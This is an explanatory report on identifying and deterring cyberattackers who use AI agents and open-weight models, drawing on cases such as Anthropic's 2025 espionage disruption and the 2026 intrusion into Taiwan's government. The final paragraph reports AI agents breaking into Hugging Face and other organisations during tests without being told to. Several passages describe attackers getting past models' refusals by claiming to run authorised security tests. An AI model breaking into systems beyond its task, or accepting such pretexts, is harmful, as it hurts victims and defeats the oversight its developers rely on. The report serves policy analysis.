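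Security firms also compare the attack with earlier ones. When several attacks share servers, software and habits, a firm treats them as the work of one group and gives it a label, such as UAT-10147 or Storm-0940. Anthropic gives similar labels to the people it catches. With a label, investigators can connect new evidence with old before anyone knows who the attackers are. The security company Trend Micro was tracking a group that had used an AI agent to help it break into six Mexican government bodies around New Year 2026. When other researchers published technical traces of such an intrusion, Trend Micro could confirm that they were describing the same group.

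Identifying the person who carried out an attack and identifying the state behind it are separate problems. An investigator may know a hacker's name and home town but not whether a government hired him, or may be sure that a government was behind an attack but be unable to name anyone who took part. Criminal courts set the highest standard, because the prosecutor must prove the case against a particular person with evidence that the defence can challenge. Intelligence agencies often refuse to expose their sources to that challenge.

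### How investigators combine clues

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) described attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, whereas many people had thought of it as a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. Technical analysts can often work out from the victim's machines how the intruder got in. Other analysts reconstruct the whole operation, including how much preparation it needed and whether it belongs to a longer campaign. Senior officials then judge who was responsible and why. The answers tend to become less certain from one stage to the next, since investigators can rarely infer a motive from an exploit's code.

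Most clues are weak by themselves, so identifying an attacker reliably depends on having many kinds of source. In 1998 the US government discovered that foreign spies were stealing data from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities, in a campaign later called Moonlight Maze. The FBI began with the digital traces and soon had more than it could handle. Military investigators added intercepted communications, human sources and overhead photographs of suspect buildings, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment. Together, these sources let them attribute the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

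A private company can sometimes learn a lot about an attacker from public material. In 2014 a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike traced the nickname "cpyy", which had appeared in several break-ins, to a man called Chen Ping. Details in office photos from Chen's online album led the researcher to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit. Rid and Buchanan found this evidence convincing because it combined several sources, though some rival firms put less trust in research on individuals.

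Probability theory helps explain why some clues are worth so much more than others. Suppose an investigator suspects either group A or group B and then finds a clue, E. The odds that it was A become

odds after the clue = odds before × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

where P(E | A) is the chance of finding the clue if A is responsible. Say that the two groups seem equally likely at first and, with invented numbers, that A uses a certain public tool in 60% of its attacks and B uses it in 50%. Finding the tool raises the probability of A only from 50% to about 55%. A private piece of code that appears in 40% of A's attacks and 1% of B's would raise it to about 98%. If B may have planted the code to incriminate A, however, the second clue is worth much less.

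Rid and Buchanan warn that formal methods of this kind can conceal a lack of insight, and an investigator can usually only guess at the numbers. The real attacker may also be neither A nor B. But the formula shows the basic problem with public tools: nearly every suspect could have used them.

### What the developer of a closed model can see

Customers of a closed model need accounts and usually a way to pay, and the developer can log the time and content of every request. The developer can see one customer attack several victims and can read the customer's instructions to the model, while each victim sees only what happened on its own network.

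Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes what a company can learn from such records. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It confirmed that the attackers had got into a handful of them. Over the following ten days it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

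Anthropic estimated from the timing and number of requests that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work. At its busiest, the system made several requests a second, far too many for a person to type. People chose the targets and stepped in for a few minutes at a time, for example to approve an exploit or decide which data to take. They had persuaded Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for security companies testing a client's defences. They also had to check its results, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. A victim's records would have shown very little of this.

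The victims' machines would also have been poor evidence because the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security professionals use every day. The attackers' own software mostly connected those tools to Claude. The closed model's logs were unusually valuable because so much else about the attack was generic.

Logs are better evidence of what attackers did than of who they were. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). But Anthropic did not publish the evidence linking the campaign to China or to the state, so outsiders have to rely on its judgement. It may have had good reason to withhold these details, because attackers learn from them what to hide next time. Rid and Buchanan recognise this drawback but argue that publishing more makes an accusation more credible and lets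 outsiders improve on it.

An account can also point to the wrong person, because the attacker may be using a stolen access key or have registered with false details. The developer may still be able to tell which organisations are under attack and warn them, even if it never learns who is responsible.

### Where an open-weight model runs

An attacker can avoid leaving these records only by running an open-weight model on his own hardware. If he uses a hosted copy, the hosting company can keep much the same logs as Anthropic. The host may be the model's developer, since companies such as DeepSeek publish their weights and also sell access to their models. If the host is in China, as DeepSeek is, a foreign investigator would need its help to get any logs it kept.

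An attacker may leave records with the developer of a closed model even when he uses a different model for his hacking. In July 2026, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking man who used DeepSeek through the open agent framework Hermes and gave it orders over Telegram. He had also tried Western AI tools through a proxy meant to hide his identity, according to Ampcus Cyber's *Chinese-Speaking Actor Uses DeepSeek and Hermes Agent for Autonomous Cyberattacks*. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had blocked his requests and that it had disabled an account linked to him.

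An attacker who uses no outside AI provider still has to reach the victim's network, and usually wants something from it. Most of the traditional clues therefore remain, though AI agents make some less useful. The last column below is an inference from how agents work.

| Clue | What it can reveal | What an AI agent may change |
|---|---|---|
| Rented servers | Registration details, payments, links to other attacks | Little, since an agent needs servers too |
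| Money | Who received a ransom or sold the data | Little, though spies may never ask for money |
| Reused code | A common author or supplier | Public frameworks fit many suspects, and a model can write new code for each attack |
| Working hours | A time zone, or an office routine | An agent can work all night |
| Language | The operator's background | A model writes many languages well, but operators may still give orders in their own |
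| Choice of target | A motive | An agent may pick some targets itself |
| Mistakes | Sometimes a real name | Agents make mistakes of their own and keep detailed logs |

Working hours were a useful clue in a 2014 American indictment of five Chinese military officers. Their systems checked for new instructions during Shanghai business hours and stopped at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. An AI agent working unattended would obscure this pattern in the victim's records, so investigators would need the operator's own messages to learn when a person was working. An operator could also fake a routine.

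Tracing payments mainly helps investigators identify criminals rather than spies. A ransom paid in cryptocurrency leaves a public record of transfers. A mixing service can obscure that record but may not hide it permanently, especially if police seize the service's records. A spy who only copies documents receives no payment from the victim for investigators to trace.

The difficulty of an attack can also narrow the list of suspects. Rid and Buchanan give the example of Stuxnet, which required such detailed knowledge of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, and such expensive test equipment, that few governments could have built it. Models weaken this reasoning for attacks that consist mostly of software, because if a mediocre attacker can produce a sophisticated exploit with a model, the exploit no longer shows that its user was an expert. They weaken it less when the attack required secret blueprints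 or centrifuges for testing.

Attackers' mistakes probably reveal more than they used to. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* explains that the man Unit 42 was studying was exposed because his agent started a file server in its own home directory. Anyone who found the server could look through the operation. Andy Piazza, a director at Unit 42, told IT Brew that his team read the man's configuration files and his instructions to the models. Investigators learned two of his aliases and placed him in Zhuhai, China. The attacker in Addis Ababa also gave himself away through his agents' logs.

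In June 2026 the security firm Hunt.io identified 13 rented servers in Hong Kong that contained similar files: attack scripts, victims' source code and the operators' logs. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attackers used both Claude Code and DeepSeek V4-Pro against governments and financial companies. When a campaign mixes closed and open-weight models in this way, no single developer receives all of its requests.

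Agent frameworks often record every step of an intrusion automatically, including what the operator asked for in plain language. Before agents, intruders had little reason to keep such a record. Anyone who obtains these files may learn more than they could from the victim's network. But researchers can read only the files that attackers fail to protect, so the published cases probably make attackers look more careless than they are. Rid and Buchanan expect sophisticated attackers to take longer to identify, although they think such attackers still reliably make mistakes.

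### The intrusion into Taiwan's government

In August 2026 the Israeli security firm Dream described an attack by AI agents on a government in Asia. Its researchers had obtained the attackers' working archive of about 1,400 files. The attack took place in 12 waves over roughly four days in early July, with up to eight agents at a time, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026). The agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They then turned to other organisations, including a nuclear safety agency and several energy companies.

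Dream did not name the country. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) relays a Financial Times report in which an unnamed source identified it as Taiwan. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs then confirmed that its monitoring units had noticed unusual activity in July and begun issuing warnings on 20 July. Taiwan therefore detected the attack within weeks, before Dream published its account.

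The ministry found clear signs that the attack came from overseas, but it did not say from where. Dream pointed to a Chinese-speaking operator because the attackers' internal reports were in simplified characters, the script used in mainland China. OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* notes that Dream did not attribute the attack to any particular person or group. CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) quotes experts who saw a high probability of a link to China but left open whether the attacker was a public or private actor.

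That caution was sensible, because simplified characters are also standard in Singapore, and Rid and Buchanan warn that a skilled attacker can fake evidence of language fairly easily. The choice of target supports the suspicion, since Taiwan's government counted an average of 2.6 million Chinese cyberattacks a day in 2025. But a long record of Chinese attacks can also lead investigators to blame Beijing before the evidence is complete. Personnel records would interest a foreign intelligence service, but also a private contractor hoping to sell to one. An investigator could be fairly confident that the operator had a connection to China, but much less confident that the Chinese state had ordered the attack.

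Accounts also differ on how independent the agents were. Dream called the operation near-autonomous, and many headlines called it fully autonomous. The ministry said the hackers combined conventional methods with AI agents. The agents' independence affects attribution because every decision a human makes can reveal a habit or a motive.

### An open framework with an unknown model

The agent frameworks used in the Taiwan attack, Hermes and OpenClaw, were open, but Lee (2026) points out in *Dark models* that Dream could not determine which model they were running. Journalists still often described the attack as an open-source operation. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* calls it "fully open source" in its headline.

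As with ARTEX, an attacker can connect an open framework to either an open-weight or a closed model. The attackers whom Anthropic caught in 2025 combined public tools with Claude, a closed model. The man in Zhuhai used Hermes with DeepSeek, whose weights are public. His choice is not evidence that the people who attacked Taiwan also used DeepSeek, because attackers who share a framework can connect it to different models.

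The model refused some steps of the attack until the operators described the work as an authorised security test, the same pretext that had worked on Claude. These refusals don't show whether the model was open-weight, because many open-weight models also have refusal training.

Investigators would know where to look next if they identified the model. If the attackers had used a closed American model, its developer could search its records for mentions of the attacked systems. We can't tell from the Taiwan case whether open weights helped the attackers stay unidentified, because nobody has established that they used an open model.

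### The Chinese groups that TeamT5 follows

TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, has been more willing to name attackers. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports the firm's finding that Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began to use AI for routine tasks and malware development. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, but it considered DeepSeek popular with Chinese hackers.

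TeamT5's evidence included scripts and logs from hackers it considers affiliated with the Chinese government. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a longer version of the same story, gives the details. A group TeamT5 calls Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write exploits, and Teleboyi used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. Huapi attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek. A fourth group, Slime22, used Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company after posing as an engineer testing the company's security.

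The evidence about the groups is stronger than the evidence about their use of open weights. The story does not establish whether the attackers ran DeepSeek on their own machines or through DeepSeek's service, so the company may hold records of some of the requests. TeamT5's analyst Charles Li said the model was popular because it is reasonably powerful and has weak safeguards, and the researchers added that it is cheap to run and easy to adapt. None of them cited secrecy, though it may still matter to the hackers.

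The doubling is harder to interpret. The story doesn't give the number of attacks before and after, or the dates TeamT5 compared. The count may have risen because AI saved the groups time, their employers wanted more from them, or TeamT5 got better at spotting attacks. The logs prove that the groups used AI, but not that AI caused the whole increase.

The same story shows how a shared supplier can confuse an investigation. Researchers found a public shared drive with thousands of screenshots from a Chinese start-up of about ten people that sold hacking software for 300,000 to 500,000 yuan ($44,500 to $74,000). At least four hacking groups had bought from it, and each ran its own campaigns. One group's activity overlapped with that of Mustang Panda, which the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs. An investigator who found the start-up's code in a victim's network might correctly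 identify the supplier and still not know which customer was responsible. Rid and Buchanan described such suppliers in 2014, long before attackers had AI agents.

| Campaign | Who had the evidence | Model | Who named a culprit, and how firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 organisations, September 2025 | Anthropic, from its own logs | Claude, closed | Anthropic named a Chinese state-sponsored group with high confidence but did not publish its evidence |
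| Taiwan's government, July 2026 | Dream, from the attackers' files; the ministry, from its monitoring | Unknown | Neither named a culprit; the ministry said "overseas" and Dream pointed to a Chinese speaker |
| Several Chinese groups, 2026 | TeamT5, from scripts and logs it obtained | DeepSeek in some cases, Claude in one | TeamT5 named groups and called them state-affiliated |

TeamT5 was willing to name groups that used DeepSeek, so a firm accusation did not require the attacker to have used a closed model. Dream had a very detailed record of one operation but would not name anyone, perhaps because it had less to compare the operation with. Three cases are too few to measure how much a developer's logs help, but they suggest that familiarity with a group's earlier attacks can partly replace those logs.

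### Whether AI helps attackers stay anonymous

Kang Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Chinese models make attacks harder to trace and punish. The models are cheap and have weak safeguards, so hackers increasingly use them. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies that make these models do not report criminal use of their products, so outside investigators lose a source of evidence and the hackers escape the authorities' attention. Lee thinks TeamT5's findings matter more than the attack on Taiwan because they show how AI could change who can see an attacker.

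He argues convincingly that evidence is lost, but much of the loss comes from the companies' silence rather than the open weights. A Taiwanese investigator would get just as little help if the attacker used a closed Chinese model whose developer reported nothing. An attacker who rented an open-weight model from a cooperative American host might leave useful logs. Open weights cause the loss only when the attacker runs the model himself.

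Lee contrasts the newer attacks with QScan, an older Chinese scanning system. QScan's machines reported to central web domains, which the US Justice Department seized in August 2026. An attacker who uses agents can avoid such a central system but still needs machines that connect to his victims. He may replace them more often, which would make each one a less useful clue.

More attacks could help attackers hide even if each attack remained equally easy to trace. Rid and Buchanan observe that investigators devote most effort to the attacks that do the most damage and may ignore the rest. If the number of attacks doubles but investigators can fully investigate only as many as before, the share they investigate halves. Lee found that people in Taiwan discussed millions of daily intrusion attempts almost routinely. Most of those attempts are probably trivial, but they make serious ones easier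 to miss.

More attacks also give a repeat offender more chances to make a mistake. If each attack has an independent chance q of exposing him, the chance that at least one of n attacks does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the chance that he makes a revealing mistake in any one attack, is 2% (an invented figure), he has about a 64% chance of being exposed over 50 attacks and about an 87% chance over 100. The calculation assumes that somebody notices the mistake and that he doesn't learn from earlier ones. It suggests that a larger total number of attacks protects a newcomer who strikes once better than a group that attacks every week.

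Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considers AI's overall effect on attribution unclear. When attackers use the same tools, they lose some of the differences in style that used to distinguish them. But investigators can also use AI, as Anthropic's team did when it relied heavily on Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data from the 2025 espionage campaign. Rid and Buchanan named shortages of skilled people and time as two serious limits on attribution, and a model that reads logs quickly could ease both.

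Lohn's view fits the evidence better than a general claim that AI makes attackers anonymous. In the published cases, AI exposed some attackers, researchers recognised others despite their use of AI, and some remain unnamed. No study has compared how often investigators find the culprit in similar attacks with and without AI.

AI probably helps investigators most with sorting evidence and linking one attack to another. It can't recover a request that nobody recorded or identify an attacker from the public tool they used. Proving that a government ordered an attack often depends on intercepted conversations or human sources, and the attacker's choice of model has little effect on either. The loss of developers' logs should therefore matter less to a country with a strong intelligence service than to a security firm, a local police force or a small state that relies mainly on technical clues.

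## Whether the law deters people who do not expect to be caught

Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an attack by the prospect of a penalty afterwards. An attacker has to decide whether to go ahead before he knows whether he will be caught, so deterrence depends on how likely he thinks that is. If he wrongly thinks he is safe, he may attack and end up in prison. Fear may also deter people who are in no real danger of being caught.

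### Becker's model

*Crime and Punishment*, by the economist Gary Becker (1968, reprinted 1974), argues that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from using his time and money in some other way. Criminals need not have unusual motives, because they may have more to gain from crime or less to lose.

If everything the attacker cares about has a price in money, and he is indifferent to risk, he attacks when

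G − C > p × F

G is the gain he expects, C is what the attack costs him, p is the chance of capture and F is the penalty. F includes the earnings and freedom lost in prison, so the same sentence is a heavier penalty for somebody with a good job. C includes any honest income he gives up. The prospect of losing that income probably keeps many capable people out of hacking, since well-paid software jobs reward many of the same skills, as Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*.

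Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker expects to gain $50,000 from an attack that costs him $5,000. He has a 0.5% chance of being caught, and the penalty would be as bad for him as losing $2 million.

| Situation | Expected penalty | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10,000 | $35,000 |
| Penalty doubles to $4 million | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Chance of capture doubles to 1% | $20,000 | $25,000 |
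| Chance of capture rises to 3% | $60,000 | −$15,000 |

The attack stops paying once the chance of capture passes 2.25%, which is $45,000 divided by $2 million.

Raising the penalty sixfold, to $12 million, would deter him just as well as raising the chance of punishment sixfold, to 3%, so these numbers don't prove that certain punishment works better than severe punishment. For somebody indifferent to risk, only the product of p and F matters. Becker saw that a government facing such people could save money on policing by catching very few offenders and punishing them extremely harshly.

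The crime data available to Becker suggested that likely capture deters real offenders more than harsh punishment does, as people with experience of the courts had long said. He showed that this follows if offenders like taking risks, because a small chance of a disastrous loss deters a gambler less than a large chance of a moderate one. Harsh penalties also have a practical limit, because few people have $12 million to lose or enough years left to serve an equivalent prison sentence.

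An AI model affects the attack's cost and expected gain, which are on the other side of the inequality. If it made the attack free, the chance of capture needed to deter the attacker would rise only from 2.25% to 2.5%. If it instead doubled his chance of success, and with it his expected gain, that threshold would rise to 4.75%, and a 3% chance of capture would no longer deter him.

### The risk as the attacker sees it

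An attacker doesn't know the true value of p. He acts on the perceived risk of capture, p̂, which is his own estimate, so he attacks when

G − C > p̂ × F

If p̂ is zero, the right-hand side is zero, so no penalty can deter him. Even at a perceived risk of 0.1%, the attacker in the example would give up only if the penalty were as bad for him as losing more than $45 million. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, likewise concludes from studies of crime that even very harsh punishment deters poorly if criminals see little chance of being caught.

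An attacker may underestimate or overestimate his chance of being caught. If the real chance is 3% and he thinks it is 0.5%, he expects to make $35,000 from an attack that will on average lose him $15,000. If he thinks it is 3% when it is really 0.5%, he passes up a crime that would on average have made him money. Police can therefore deter attackers by convincing them that they are more likely to be caught, even without catching more of them, though the effect may not last if nobody ever hears of an arrest.

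Tyler (2024) reviewed the research and found that people's estimates of the risk of punishment often, but not always, influence whether they break rules. The likelihood of punishment matters most, then its speed, then its severity. Nagin's *Deterrence* (2017) describes one exception, a study by Randi Hjalmarsson. When young American men reached the age at which courts treat them as adults, their estimate of the risk of jail for car theft rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points, but Hjalmarsson found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

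### Two hundred attacks

A 0.5% chance of capture is easy to ignore for one attack, but it adds up over many, as does the chance of a revealing mistake. Over 200 independent attacks, the chance that police catch the attacker at least once is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. AI agents make it realistic for a person working alone to carry out that many attacks.

The attacker's income grows along with his accumulated risk of being caught. If he stops when he is caught, incurs the $2 million penalty once and keeps what he has made, he carries out about 127 attacks on average. Each is worth $35,000 after allowing for the risk, for a total of roughly $4.4 million. By Becker's rule he should carry on. The accumulated risk would stop him only if he dreads prison more than the average implies, or if he has already made enough money.

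Courts can make attacks less worth the risk by taking the proceeds. Collier, Thomas and colleagues report in *Booting the Booters* (2019) that one man who had used Mirai, software that hijacks devices to flood websites with traffic, had to pay $8.6 million in restitution. If an attacker could lose everything he has earned, each successful attack leaves him with more to lose if he attacks again.

The 63% figure also depends on each attack carrying a separate risk of capture, which often isn't the case. Suppose that 90% of attackers live in countries where nobody will arrest them, and that the other 10% face a 5% chance of capture per attack. The average chance per attack is still 0.5%. But after 200 attacks each, police will have caught almost everyone in the exposed group and nobody in the protected one, or about 10% of attackers rather than 63%. A gang that knows it is in the protected group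 has no reason to fear arrest, however many attacks it carries out.

Attacks by one person can also be linked. If he runs them all from one server, a single mistake may expose them all, so he faces something closer to one large risk than 200 small ones. His risk may fall as he learns, or rise as investigators connect his attacks and find out more about him.

### Certainty and severity

Criminologists have tested deterrence mostly on street crime. Durlauf and Nagin found overwhelming evidence that deterrence can work, but little evidence that harsher sentences deter much more. Nagin later specified that the certainty of being caught is what deters people, and that there is very little evidence on whether making conviction or prison more certain after arrest has the same effect.

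Some of the best studies compare similar people who face different sentences. In California, a third serious offence could bring 25 years or more in prison. People with two such convictions had arrest rates about 20% lower than comparable people with one, but the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending did not fall noticeably when people turned 18 and began to face much heavier punishment.

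Studies of policing found clearer effects. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, roughly doubling police patrols in the places with the most crime reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%. During terrorism alerts in Washington, when police presence around the Mall may have risen by half, crime there also fell.

Hiring more cybercrime investigators may still not deter hackers. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly by being visible where somebody might otherwise commit it. He found little evidence that better investigation afterwards does much to raise the risk of arrest, and investigating afterwards is most of what police can do about hacking. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's whole police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Breaking into a computer from another country is more like fraud than robbery. The research on street crime is therefore a good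 reason to doubt that longer sentences would deter hackers, but a weaker reason to expect much from more arrests.

Nagin also discusses the "fear of arrest", which includes the fear of losing a job or the respect of family and friends. An arrest can bring these losses even if the court is lenient. They would matter a lot to a student hoping for a career in security and very little to a criminal whose neighbours don't mind what he does.

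### What happened when police acted online

Most measurements of online deterrence concern denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or a home connection with traffic until it stops working. Researchers can count these attacks from outside. People with no technical skill can order them from websites called booters, which charge from a few dollars a month.

In *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (2017), Hui, Kim and Wang tested whether the Convention on Cybercrime reduced attacks. The treaty commits countries to help each other's investigations, for example by preserving computer data. They studied attacks on 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. According to HKUST (2017), Hui's university, enforcing the treaty reduced attacks by an average of 11.8%, and by up to 68.7% in countries that accepted it without reservations. Countries with reservations saw no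 decline.

Countries choose whether to join a treaty, and those that join may also be improving their security in other ways, which could explain a fall in attacks. The finding about reservations makes that explanation less likely, because attackers seemed to respond to whether a country would preserve evidence for foreign police. But some of the attacks moved to countries outside the treaty, so the world gained less than the treaty's members did. Wang and Kim's earlier *Cyber Attacks* (2009) counted attacks by country of origin and estimated that joining reduced them by about 16% to 25%. Both studies count attacks without knowing who was behind them, and both predate the modern ransomware business.

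Some hackers do think about the law. A 2008 forum post that Hui and colleagues reproduce advises, "Never hack without knowing the laws", and recommends using them to one's advantage, as an attacker does when he picks victims in countries that won't cooperate.

Collier and colleagues looked at particular police actions. They modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for seasonal changes and the upward trend, and found five periods when attacks fell well below the expected level.

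| What happened | Average fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the Webstresser booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Mirai sentencing and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains, and three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

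Because the researchers found the drops in attacks first and then matched them to events, a few of the matches could be coincidence. Several other arrests and sentences in the period had no visible effect. Differences between countries make the link more believable. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but not clearly in Russia, which is reluctant to extradite suspects. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge, since Dutch police had led the operation.

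The same study evaluated adverts meant to change the perceived risk. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in the UK who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. Attacks on the UK stopped growing while those on the US continued to rise. Collier and colleagues called the reduction lasting, but in their own data, attacks on the UK rose again from August. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, put the cost at only a few thousand pounds and say the effect vanished soon after the adverts stopped. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, studied seven later campaigns in Europe, and Vu, Kristoff and colleagues describe the short-term effects of those campaigns as mixed.

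In a larger operation, police seized 49 booter domains in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023. The National Crime Agency also set up fake booters. Anyone who registered with one received a warning, and police visited a few of them. The aim was to make customers doubt that any booter was safe.

More than half of the booters seized in the first round returned, typically within a day, and all of those seized in the second round returned. Customers were slower to come back, and the revived sites had 80% to 90% fewer visitors. The first round cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40% for no more than about six weeks, and the second had little effect. But Vu and colleagues found that some people on forums and chat channels had begun to feel less safe, and some operators left the business. Customers also had many other booters to choose from. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that many remained after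 the smaller FBI seizure in 2018.

Warnings seem to have less effect on people who have already broken in. In 2014 David Maimon and colleagues published two experiments in which intruders broke into computers set up for that purpose, some of which displayed a legal warning. Intruders who saw the warning did not leave at once or return less often, but their visits were shorter.

The people in these studies are mostly booter customers, many of them probably minors. The rest are booter operators and intruders who attack whatever is poorly protected. They are far more like a lone beginner with a downloaded model than a ransomware affiliate who already makes a living from crime. The results suggest that beginners respond to even a mild warning, but someone has to keep repeating it.

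### How often police catch anyone

Murphy and Stone note that police have repeatedly tracked down people behind especially damaging attacks, and think the threat of punishment prevents more attacks than a purely economic model would predict. That threat is hard to measure, because many victims never report an attack and police often can't tell which attacks came from the same attacker. Third Way, an American think tank, estimated in 2018 that the authorities took action in only about 3 of every 1,000 reported incidents.

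An individual attacker's chance of arrest differs from that 0.3%, because a single arrest can account for hundreds of incidents and the figure averages careless beginners with gangs that no foreign police force can reach. If each attack carried an independent 0.3% risk of arrest, someone who made 200 attacks would have about a 45% chance of being arrested.

Customers of booters, which rent out attacks, seem to run very little risk. One booter, vDOS, had tens of thousands of users and carried out more than 150,000 attacks. In December 2016, police in 13 countries jointly targeted users of such services, arresting 34 and questioning and cautioning 101. The risk is low partly because police mostly pursue operators and warn young users instead of prosecuting them. A beginner who has never heard of an arrest may therefore judge the risk of renting an attack correctly but underestimate the risk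 of using an AI agent to break into a company.

Operation Endgame is a continuing international police campaign against the suppliers of malware that gives criminals their first access to a network. After the operation's first big action in May 2024, Europol announced four arrests, more than 100 servers taken offline and more than 2,000 domains under police control. In *Open weight models make the Mythos debate moot*, Wilson and Uren call the operation a great success but say that criminal businesses recover, so police have to keep disrupting them.

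Europol's figures measure what the police did, not how many attacks they prevented. Four arrests are unlikely to frighten many people, but losing 100 servers costs criminals money and delays them whether or not it frightens them. If Endgame reduced crime, it probably did so more by disrupting criminals' work than by deterring them.

### Is the law irrelevant to someone who is safe?

People often argue that a hacker with an open-weight model will not be caught, so the law is irrelevant. They assume that his real chance of capture is close to zero, that he knows this, that everyone he depends on is equally safe, and that the law can prevent crime only by frightening him.

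The claim that an attacker is unlikely to be caught is true of some attackers. A ransomware affiliate whose country will not arrest or extradite him can ignore foreign prosecutors as long as he stays at home and his government's policy doesn't change. Open weights have little effect on his risk, since he was just as safe when he rented his tools. The claim is much weaker for a beginner in a country that cooperates with foreign police. Running the model himself avoids leaving records with its developer, but the attacker in Addis Ababa gave himself away through a server he had broken into and his own CV.

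Researchers who interviewed booter operators in 2014 found them unconcerned about the police. In the following years, police arrested the alleged operators of vDOS, LizardStresser, Webstresser and several other services. Someone who sees no risk of being caught will attack whatever the penalty, so the law fails his first victims. But misplaced confidence also makes him careless and therefore easier to catch, so the law may still protect later victims.

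Newcomers differ from established criminals because many have not yet decided to attack anyone. They also have more to lose, since a conviction could keep them from starting a lawful career. They often don't know the law either. Vu and colleagues report that many booter users wrongly believe they are doing nothing illegal. A downloadable model may bring in many more newcomers, which would make cheap warnings more useful. A model gives no such warning once somebody has removed its refusals, so the warning would have to appear where people look for the model or for advice on using it.

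Attackers who are safe from arrest may still depend on people the law can reach. The longest-lasting fall in attacks in the table above came after an FBI agent telephoned the owner of HackForums, who then closed the forum's market for booters. This worked without the customers or most of the sellers having to fear arrest, because they depended on a forum owner whom the FBI could contact. Ransomware gangs similarly depend on money launderers and hosting companies, even if an AI agent does their programming.

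These helpers are criminally liable only if they knew what they were doing. According to Just Security, a legal journal, American law requires that an accomplice take part deliberately, and that a conspirator join an agreement and intend the crime to happen. A hosting company that is merely careless about its customers would usually escape conviction. It may still cooperate when the police ask, as HackForums did, because it has a business to protect.

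An arrest can also prevent crime without deterring anybody, because a hacker in prison can't easily attack anyone. Criminologists call this incapacitation. The FBI's action in December 2018 closed two of the three largest booters, and one of the closed services did not reappear until March, under a similar name. But Nagin found that prison makes people no less likely to reoffend than a community sentence does, and perhaps slightly more likely. In a market with many sellers, an arrest may also just send customers to a competitor.

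Open-weight models could weaken incapacitation in particular. Murphy and Stone argue that until recently the number of attacks depended on how many trained people were available, since there were always more vulnerable companies than attackers had time for. Under those conditions, arresting one skilled attacker prevented all the attacks he would have made. If a model lets his less skilled partner do the same work, arresting him will prevent fewer attacks.

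So the argument holds for attackers who are beyond the law's reach, know it, and don't need anyone within its reach. Some established gangs meet these conditions, but most of the beginners who gain a new ability from a downloaded model do not.

### When the AI agent chose to break in

An attacker whom police do catch may have the new excuse that he only gave his AI agent a task and the agent decided to hack somebody. According to Lawfare's summary, the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to go beyond the access one has. But the law repeatedly requires that a person acted "knowingly" or "intentionally".

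The excuse fails if he told the agent to break in, even if the agent picked the flaw. Knowingly using an unknown flaw to enter somebody else's system is a crime, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), and his intention is the same whether he types the commands himself or leaves them to an agent. Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that the White House has directed prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to access computers illegally.

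The law's requirements are harder to determine when the task was lawful. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get information that would help them complete a test, and Anthropic then disclosed that its models had got into three organisations during tests. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) asked whether a company could face liability under the hacking law when no human had told the AI to break in.

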